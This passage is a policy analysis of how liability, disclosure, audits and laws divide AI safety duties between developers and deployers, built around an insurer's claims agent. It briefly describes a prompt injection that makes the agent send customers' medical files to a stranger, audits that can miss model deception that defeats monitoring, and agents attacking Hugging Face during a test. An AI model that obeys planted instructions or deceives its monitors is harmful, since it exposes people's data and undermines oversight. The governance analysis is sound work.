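Suppose the insurer lets its claims agent open every customer's medical file, although it needs only those of people with open claims. A hidden instruction then makes the agent send thousands of files to a stranger. Much of the harm falls on customers whose files the agent never needed, so even an informed insurer might have spent too little on preventing it. That is a supply-side failure, and Version B would place the duty on the developer.

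But the insurer could have prevented most of the harm by restricting the agent's access, which might have taken an employee a day. The developer did not know which files the agent could open. It could have made the model more resistant to hidden instructions, but no developer can yet promise that such attacks will always fail.

The answer changes if the developer sells a ready-made agent that can open everything by default. If 500 insurers each spent $20,000 working out safe settings, they would spend $10 million in total, whereas the developer might design restrictive defaults for $500,000. An insurer that later widened the agent's access would do so deliberately and would again be the cheapest cost avoider for the additional risk.

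### Aircraft and nuclear power plants

Aviation regulators place duties on both the manufacturer and the operator of an aircraft. The manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that the aircraft's design meets safety standards. An airline needs an operator's certificate and must show it can train its crews, maintain its aircraft and run its flights safely. The two sets of precautions address different causes of accidents, much like retraining and human review in the example where both firms should act.

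Aviation also has a rule for modifications, which Williams and colleagues describe. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to save fuel, for example, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must show that the change is compatible with the original design and that the whole aircraft remains safe. Small changes receive less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign may require a completely new certificate.

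This system would be harder to apply to the claims agent because a developer can replace a model within months, while an aircraft may fly for decades. If every update required a new certificate for both the model and the agent, the insurer might still be waiting for one approval when the next update arrived. Lighter treatment of minor updates would help, but regulators would need a way to identify them.

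By contrast, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident even if it was not negligent, and victims generally can't sue the company that supplied the reactor. Victims therefore don't have to find out who was at fault. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and suppliers don't have to insure the same accident too. The operator also faces strict rules before any accident, including site-specific licences, continuous inspections and training requirements.

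Nuclear plants have few operators. Frontier AI has few developers and many customers, so a lawmaker who wanted to channel liability for catastrophes to one firm should choose the developer, even though the insurer operates the claims agent.

For a wrongful refusal, the insurer would be the better choice. The claimant already has a contract with it, and it can afford to pay. But if the model partly caused the refusal, the insurer would have to recover the developer's share by contract, and the standard terms described earlier would limit that recovery to about a year's fees.

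## Disclosure, audits and certification as remedies for missing information

If the insurer could see how safe each model was, it would matter less which firm the law made liable for the claims agent, as long as someone in the supply chain had to pay for all the harm. In theory, developers might supply that information without a law requiring it.

### Why silence should give a poor product away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists call the result unraveling. Suppose five developers sell models that are worth 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 to the insurer. Each developer knows its model's worth and can prove it at no cost. If none of them does, the insurer pays the average, 80, for each model.

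The developers whose models are worth 90 and 100 then gain by proving it. The three models left are worth 70 on average, so the developer at 80 discloses as well. That lowers the average to 65, and the developer at 70 follows. Only the developer with the worst model stays silent, so the insurer can tell that its model is worth 60.

The result holds only if buyers can verify what developers disclose, disclosure is cheap, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If developers could lie without risk, all five would claim to be worth 100 and the insurer would ignore their claims. If proof cost 12, only the two best developers would supply it, because the one worth 80 would be left with 68 after paying for it but could get 70 by staying silent. If buyers inferred nothing from silence, they would still pay 80 for an undisclosed model, and the two worst developers would profit from not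 disclosing.

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) reviews later research on these conditions. Fishman and Hagerty (2003) found that voluntary disclosure may fail when some customers can't understand it, and that mandatory disclosure can then leave people better off. Board (2009) found that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

Frontier developers disclose capabilities roughly as the theory predicts, but not risks. In the transparency index discussed earlier, nearly all of them published capability results, but few published risk test results. The insurer can check a capability claim on its own files, but developers rarely release what others would need to repeat their risk tests. Those tests may be cheap for a company with billions in revenue, but publishing a bad result can help a claimant's lawyer or an attacker.

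A developer's silence is also hard to interpret, as the missing British tests showed. An insurer that assumed the worst of every developer without published risk results would have ruled out nine of the 13 developers in the index. For rare catastrophes, the developer may not know the risk either, in which case an insurer could infer nothing about the model from its silence.

### A disclosure rule for hospital software

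When developers don't disclose information voluntarily, the law can require them to. The United States tried this for hospital software with a rule called HTI-1, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published in January 2024. From January 2025, makers of federally certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 items of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and funded it, its intended use, its known risks, the data used to train it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds to this list the uses for which the tool was not suitable. The software had to present all this in plain language and, as a legal commentary published by Mondaq explains, show where certain items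 were missing.

Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. Hospitals need it to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so few software makers could realistically ignore the rule. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label.

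The rule lasted about two years. From 28 December 2026, its successor, HTI-5, removes all 31 items, along with software makers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC made the change because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The law firm Reed Smith says ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it first proposed the change.

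This is weak evidence that the information was useless, because it comes from the companies that had to comply and concerns doctors and nurses, who seldom choose the software they work with. A hospital could benefit from reading the label once before buying, even if no doctor ever opened it. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, which represents the buyers, asked ONC to keep the requirement. But hospitals might want a label mainly to save work or to have someone to blame. Neither side's argument shows whether the information led any hospital to choose a safer tool.

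Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves. According to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), ONC answered the broader complaint that deregulation moves costs from software makers to their customers. It said that customers probably already pay for the removed functions and might in future see what each one costs. It also assumed that developers would spend their savings on innovation, so hospitals should not expect lower prices. A large hospital group may get the same 31 items written into its contract, but a rural hospital with no lawyer to spare probably won't. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

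Even at its strictest, the rule would have been a poor source of information about a frontier model, because it applied to the company that sold the hospital software. If that company had built its tool on another developer's model, it might have had little to report about the training data.

### Four levels of audit

With an audit, unlike a label, the buyer needs to understand only the auditor's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine confidential information about a developer and publish their conclusions. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how far others can rely on the result.

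| Level | Duration | What auditors have access to | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model by API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
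| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model in full; all training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
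| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At level 1, auditors take most of the developer's statements on trust. They might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. At level 3, they could confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Level 4 would be strict enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

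In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-year if companies and others invested in it. They described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible for now. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against AI risks, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. Audits are in short supply, since probably only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of evaluation.

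Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. No ordinary insurer would pay $1 million to examine one supplier. But if the developer has 10,000 business customers, a single $1 million audit costs $100 per customer. The auditors can also do things the insurer can't at any price, such as testing the model without its safeguards and reading records of past incidents.

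The insurer would still need its own tests even if the model were audited. Outside evaluators mostly study risks that even a large buyer can't assess for itself, including biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by the model. Their reports would not cover wrongful refusals, but the insurer can test for those with its 3,000 settled claims.

Auditors can also assess a product correctly but misjudge the company that makes it, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer might guard its public service well while its staff use a version with fewer safeguards, or its training computers are easy to break into. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company, including the systems it uses internally. An audit of OpenAI's products alone might not have covered the test in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

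### Payment, ageing results and secrets

Developers currently pay for part of AI auditing, and philanthropists pay for most of the rest. A developer that dislikes one auditor's report can hire a more lenient auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits might then become rubber stamps, which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Fixed fees don't solve the problem, because the auditor still wants the next contract and access to the next model.

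Independence rules in other fields typically treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers would get 20% of its fees from each if they paid equally. It could look for other customers, but the best solution may be for someone else to pay. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy. A levy of 0.01% on the $65 billion in annual revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic would raise $6.5 million, which might pay for an audit at level 3. There is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one, but they want an official body to inspect auditors, like the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

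Audit results also go out of date. An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. If the developer replaces its model every three months and a level 2 audit takes as long, the report might describe a model that is no longer on sale. Brundage and colleagues propose checking a company's management once or twice a year, a new model at release, and the API's behaviour continuously and automatically. A certificate would lapse when something important changed. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count, and a certificate that lapsed with every small update would be worth little to the insurer.

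A third objection is that some details should stay secret. A full description of a safeguard may help an attacker get around it, and details of the training may help a rival. This is a good argument against publishing everything but a weaker one against audits, in which a few people see the details under a confidentiality agreement. METR has read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have also tried out software that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side revealing its secrets, though so far only on small systems that no customer uses. Secrecy does mean that the insurer has to trust the auditor, so it matters more who pays for the audit.

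### Certificates that only some buyers understand

A truthful certificate may still fail if too few customers understand it. Zhang and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in a preprint that was not peer reviewed. Two developers each choose between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more. The maker of a reliable model can buy a certificate, but only some customers understand it. The others choose by price and speed, although the reliable model would give them fewer errors too.

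In a simplified case, the certificate is free and a fixed share λ of customers understands it. If only one developer offers the reliable model, its profit per customer in the market, before development costs, is

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² / 18t

Here v is what a customer saves through fewer errors, ℓ is what the slower service costs the customer, and c is the developer's extra running cost per customer. The term t measures how strongly customers prefer one developer for unrelated reasons, such as the software they already use.

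Suppose there are 1,000 customers, v is $12,000, ℓ is $1,000, c is $2,000 and t is $10,000. If both developers sell ordinary models, each earns $5 million. Building the reliable model costs $2 million.

| Customers who understand the certificate | Profit from being the only reliable developer, before the $2m | Developers that build the reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.00m | None |
| 50% | $6.05m | None |
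| 75% | $7.20m | One |
| 100% | $8.45m | Both |

When half the customers understand the certificate, neither developer builds the reliable model, because it would cost $2 million and earn only an extra $1.05 million. But if one of them built it, developers and customers together would be about $2.9 million better off. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Standardised tests and clearer reports could help the market escape the trap by raising the share of customers who understand what they are buying.

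Liability could achieve the same result without giving anyone new information. If the developer of the ordinary model faced $3,000 more in expected damages per customer, the reliable model would be as profitable at 50% as it otherwise is at 75%, and one developer would build it.

The law could also ban the ordinary model. Customers would gain $9 million after accounting for higher prices and slower service, and the two developers would spend a total of $4 million on development, for a net gain of $5 million. The developers would dislike the ban because competition would pass the gain on to customers and each developer's profit would fall to $3 million.

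A minimum standard can leave some customers worse off, though, because they don't all benefit equally from reliability. A marketing agency whose staff rewrite every draft might save only $1,000 through fewer errors, so the reliable model's extra $3,000 in costs and delay would leave it $2,000 worse off. With these numbers, the ban pays off only if at least 55% of customers resemble the insurer. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), which builds on Akerlof's market for lemons, found that such standards are most likely to help where buyers care a lot about quality and good quality is cheap to provide. Leland also warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard may set it too high or too low.

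### Licensed private regulators

Someone has to write the standard and keep it up to date. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments lack the technical skill to do this for AI, and that industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. It proposes that the government set the required outcome and license private regulators to find ways of achieving it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system might regulate.

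In the running example, the government might require that insurers refuse no more than 1% of valid claims. One private regulator might send inspectors, while another might connect its software to the insurer's system and recheck a random sample every night. The insurer would choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less of a nuisance.

It might also choose whichever regulator was more lenient. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators against the required outcome. Hadfield and Freedman, who propose a similar system of licensed verifiers, would let the government revoke the verifiers' licences. This could work for wrongful refusals. If a lenient regulator's clients refused 2% of valid claims, government inspectors who reopened 3,000 valid claims would find about 60 wrongful refusals rather than the permitted 30.

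Hadfield and Clark's approach, in which the government judges regulators by their results, is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 95% chance. The government could not tell them apart by their results and would have to judge their methods, which requires the technical skill that the approach assumes it lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every case.

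### Remedies for buyers that bind developers

Most of these proposals respond to a failure on the buyers' side of the market, but nearly all of them place requirements on the seller. Hospital software makers had to write the labels, developers have to open their records to auditors or pay for a certificate, and a minimum standard applies to whoever builds the model. Regulatory markets are the main exception, since Hadfield and Clark would also apply them to banks, employers and other companies that use AI.

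The main reason to place disclosure and audit duties on developers is cost. As with food labels, one disclosure or audit can serve all of a developer's customers. This counts against Version A of the economic argument, because a duty on developers may be the cheapest remedy even if that version's premises about buyers are true.

Lawmakers can also have buyers demand audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A government agency would then only need to check that an audit exists, which is easier than assessing the risks itself. But the rule would work only if developers agreed to the audits, and an agency that depends on one of a few suppliers may find it hard to insist on them.

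### Harm that informed buyers would still ignore

In the earlier example, even a perfect audit report would not get the flaw repaired. The insurer would still offer at most $2 million towards the $3 million repair, because the other $8 million of expected harm falls on third parties.

The report can protect third parties only if it reaches someone with the power or incentive to act on it. A regulator could order the repair, or victims could use the report in court. Hadfield and Freedman point out that private oversight has no consequences unless the law specifies who is liable, and that insurers can't price AI risks without such rules.

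They also favour rewarding developers that submit to verification. A bill introduced in Ohio would have courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing the liability of certified providers. This would encourage developers to seek certificates, but it could weaken their incentive to make repairs. If a certificate cut the developer's expected damages from $8 million to less than $1 million, the repair would no longer be worth its cost to the developer, even with the insurer's $2 million. Third parties would then be worse off than under full liability, unless the verifier required the repair before issuing the certificate.

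## How current laws divide duties between developers and deployers

Legislators have not consistently followed either version of the economic argument. The European Union gives separate duties to each firm in the supply chain. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models, while a new law in Colorado places most of its duties on deployers. These laws differ in whom they bind, what they require developers to tell deployers, and which market failure they address.

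### Separate duties along the chain in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a finished AI system, and the deployer. The insurer in the running example would be both a system provider and a deployer, because it builds the claims agent itself and uses it under its own name.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required model providers to supply documentation to firms that build on their models. This partly makes up for those firms' lack of information about the models. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and let them meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the rules on acceptable use, and the type and origin of the training data.

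The annex doesn't mention the results of risk tests. Developers of the most capable models have to test for what the Act calls systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but they answer to the European Commission's AI Office, not to their customers. So the insurer may learn which languages the model handles well but not how often it follows hidden instructions, unless the developer treats that as a limitation it has to describe. The duties on systemic risk address a supply-side failure, since much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

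The Act's heaviest duties on system providers and deployers apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life or health insurance. Providers must manage risks, design the system so that people can oversee it, and give deployers instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it performs. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include household or motor claims, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the claims agent.

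A deployer can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. If an insurer took a chatbot sold for general office work and used it to set individual health premiums, it would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker didn't choose that use and may not know about it, so the duties fall on the insurer, which could most easily have avoided the risk.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. EU institutions reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the Act, and the amended law postpones them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, the developer of a general-purpose model has more duties under the Act than a company that uses AI to reject job applicants.

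### Who pays for harm in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. The maker of a defective component is liable too.

If a company builds a general-purpose model into home-heating software and a defect in the model starts a fire, a family whose home is damaged could claim its whole loss from either that company or the model's developer. No contract could take that right away. This gives the developer a reason it might otherwise lack to prevent harm to people it never deals with.

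However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If the agent refuses a valid insurance claim, the claimant has lost only money and can't sue under the directive. Companies can't sue under it either, so it would not have helped a business in the position of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover more of these cases. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and in some cases presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

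The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament think the law doesn't fully protect individuals or European businesses when a large developer's experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act provides penalties for developers that break its rules, but it doesn't give a company attacked by an agent the right to damages.

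### Three states that regulate frontier developers

American states first tried to make frontier developers liable for harm. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, several states turned to transparency laws instead (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The first to pass, California's SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a law that applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks. Under the California law, companies with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

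| Duty under SB 53 | Which frontier developers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large ones | Everyone |
| Publish a report on each new model | All; large ones must add their risk assessments | Everyone |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use of models, usually every three months | Large ones | California's Office of Emergency Services |
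| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | All | Public authorities |
| Protect employees who report dangers | All | – |

SB 53 doesn't require developers to send their customers anything, though customers can read what developers publish. The insurer might learn how a developer prepares for a major cyberattack, but it would learn nothing about wrongful refusals. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 therefore mainly addresses a supply-side failure, and its rule on internal use covers models that have no buyer.

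The committee also notes that the law sets no standards for these disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, but it chooses its own safeguards. A large developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue.

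New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature revise it. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the revisions as bringing the two laws closer together. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

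Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which copies much of California's law but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says these audits will start in 2028. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, which in practice includes every major frontier developer. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

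OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company regards the three nearly identical laws as the basis of a national standard. A single standard is cheaper to follow than three different ones, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of whether the standard is strict enough.

California also passed two laws on auditing in 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which developers can choose to hire. If someone later sues the developer, a court may consider the audit but isn't bound by it. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029.

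In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consider compulsory verification and emergency shutdowns. The recommendations California published on 18 November include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026), but they would become law only if the legislature passed them.

### Colorado's dispute over who should pay

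Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive AI law in an American state. Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025) explains that developers and deployers of high-risk systems would each have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law covered important decisions in areas such as housing, jobs and health care, and required risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

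Critics of the Colorado AI Act, including Governor Jared Polis, wanted changes before its February 2026 effective date. An attempt to amend it in the regular 2025 session failed partly because developers and deployers couldn't agree on who should be responsible for how customers use a model after its release, according to David Stauss, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*.

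Polis put the question on the agenda of a special session that August. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and author of the 2024 act, introduced a replacement bill with simpler disclosure rules. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that late on 24 August he added an amendment making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* also treats this clause as crucial, but places it in an earlier version of the bill.

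Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the companies at fault. Suppose a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejects a tenant, and a court awards the tenant $100,000. The court finds the developer 30% at fault and the landlord 70%, but the landlord has only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the remaining $80,000 from the developer.

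| Rule | Landlord pays | Developer pays | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Each pays only its own share | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

The amendment would have worked much like the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier analysed. It would have given developers a reason to be careful about their customers as well as their software.

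Industry groups objected that developers would have been liable for discrimination even though they don't deal directly with consumers, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). This objection is weak if the software itself discriminates, because the developer can correct it without meeting an applicant, but stronger if the landlord gave the software misleading data. Technology companies also warned that developers would leave Colorado because no other state had such a rule.

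By Monday morning the agreement was breaking down. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the main obstacle was how liable developers and deployers should be. Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together, but that big technology companies rejected the liability. State representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest when it was reduced to delaying the 2024 act. The Senate then voted 32 to 2 to postpone the act until 30 June 2026.

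Some deployers welcomed the delay too. Organisations representing school boards and school executives had said they couldn't afford to comply by February. A school district that uses AI to sort applications is a deployer like any bank, but has far less money for lawyers and impact assessments.

### What became law in Colorado

Colorado replaced the 2024 act during the delay. A federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, with what CBS News describes as broad bipartisan support (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

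Colorado's new law removes much of what developers and deployers had to do. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which also contributed to the delay in Europe. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay it.

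The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* still gives both firms something to do. Suppose a bank buys software that a developer sells for screening loan applications. The developer has to tell the bank:

- which uses it intends, and which it knows to be harmful or inappropriate;
- which kinds of data it used for training, as far as it knows;
- what limitations and risks it knows about;
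- how to use, monitor and review the system;
- when an update is likely to affect the results.

The bank must tell applicants that it uses the software. If it refuses someone a loan, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for a human review, which the bank must provide where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the original evidence and may not simply accept the software's recommendation. This requirement guards against tired reviewers approving whatever the software proposes, but someone would still have to check that the bank complies.

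These duties help fill gaps in what the bank and the applicant know, but the developer only has to pass on limitations it knows about. The new law does less to uncover problems that nobody has found yet than the 2024 act, whose impact assessments would have made companies look for them.

The legislature chose the opposite of Rodriguez's amendment on liability. If a bank's loan decision breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, courts will divide the blame between the bank and the software's developer according to their relative fault, and the act adds no new joint and several liability. The developer is liable only if the bank used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The rejected tenant in the example would get $50,000 unless another law allowed more.

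The act voids contract terms that make one firm cover the damages for another's part in unlawful discrimination. A developer can therefore no longer make the bank pay for discrimination the developer caused, as some standard terms might otherwise require. Such a term can still protect the developer if the bank used the software for a purpose the developer never intended and the developer met its disclosure duties.

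The developer of a general-purpose model may avoid most of these duties. The act covers a component only if its maker designed, marketed or otherwise intended it for such decisions. It does not cover a component that a customer built into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. If the insurer buys ordinary API access and builds its own claims agent, the frontier developer might not have to give the insurer any documentation. The act therefore most helps buyers of finished, specialised products, which are often easier to assess than frontier models.

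Colorado's act covers insurance claims decisions, but it deems insurers already subject to a state law on algorithms and consumer data to be compliant when they practise insurance. Hospitals and other health organisations also have a broad exemption. Colorado thus leaves some AI regulation to rules for individual industries.

### Competing proposals in Congress

Two bills in the US Senate would settle Colorado's dispute in opposite ways. One of them, the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from lawsuits over their AI's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical information about its model and tell professionals about known limitations. Developers who acted recklessly would lose the protection.

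The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced three months later, would let victims sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers could also face liability, particularly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Congress has passed neither bill.

| Situation | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew that its model confuses two drugs and warned the doctor | The developer has protection; the doctor may be liable | The warning helps the developer, but the patient could still argue that the design was defective |
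| The developer knew but didn't warn | The developer can lose its protection | The patient can sue over the missing warning |
| The developer never tested for such errors | The developer may keep its protection, since it had no known limitation to disclose | The patient can argue that a careful developer would have found the fault |

The RISE Act resembles Version A of the economic argument because it would inform the buyer and then leave the buyer responsible for the result. This makes sense for errors a doctor can catch by checking the dose, but it works much less well for faults no doctor can detect. It also gives developers little reason to look for problems they would then have to disclose. The AI LEAD Act is closer to Version B. It would give developers a reason to look for problems, but it might also make them pay for mistakes a doctor could have prevented more easily.

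In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their deployment. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes this as part of a trend in Washington towards regulating how companies use AI but not how they build it. The ban would have threatened the three frontier laws but probably not Colorado's rules for deployers.

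A month later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers more closely. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly compliance audits. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. This goes beyond SB 53, under which a developer can comply fully with a weak framework. The bill would override some state laws. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

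Tam reports that none of the bipartisan proposals for compulsory audits, incident reports or shutdown powers has become law. But according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Anthropic had to cut customers off from its latest models in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had invoked export controls. The department dropped the restriction a few weeks later, after informal talks. This shows that the government can act against a developer without a new statute, but neither developers nor their customers can predict when it will.

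### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has no general AI statute that divides safety duties between developers and deployers. It still follows the sector-based approach of its 2023 white paper. For an insurer that uses AI to handle claims, the most important regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority. The insurer has to treat claimants fairly whether a person or an AI handles the claim, and it can't excuse a wrongful refusal by blaming the model.

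This approach places most of the burden on deployers because sector regulators already supervise them. It gives the insurer no special right to information from the developer, and the AI Security Institute's tests remain voluntary.

### The laws and bills compared

| Law or proposal | Who is bound | What developers must tell deployers | Failure it mainly addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
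| EU AI Act | Model providers, system providers and deployers | What the model can and can't do, acceptable uses, type and origin of training data | Both | Duties on model providers apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components | Nothing specific to AI | Supply side | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
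| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Nothing directly, but customers can read published reports | Supply side | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Supply side | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Supply side | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, and developers that sell systems for important decisions | Intended uses, known risks, kinds of training data, updates | Demand side | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
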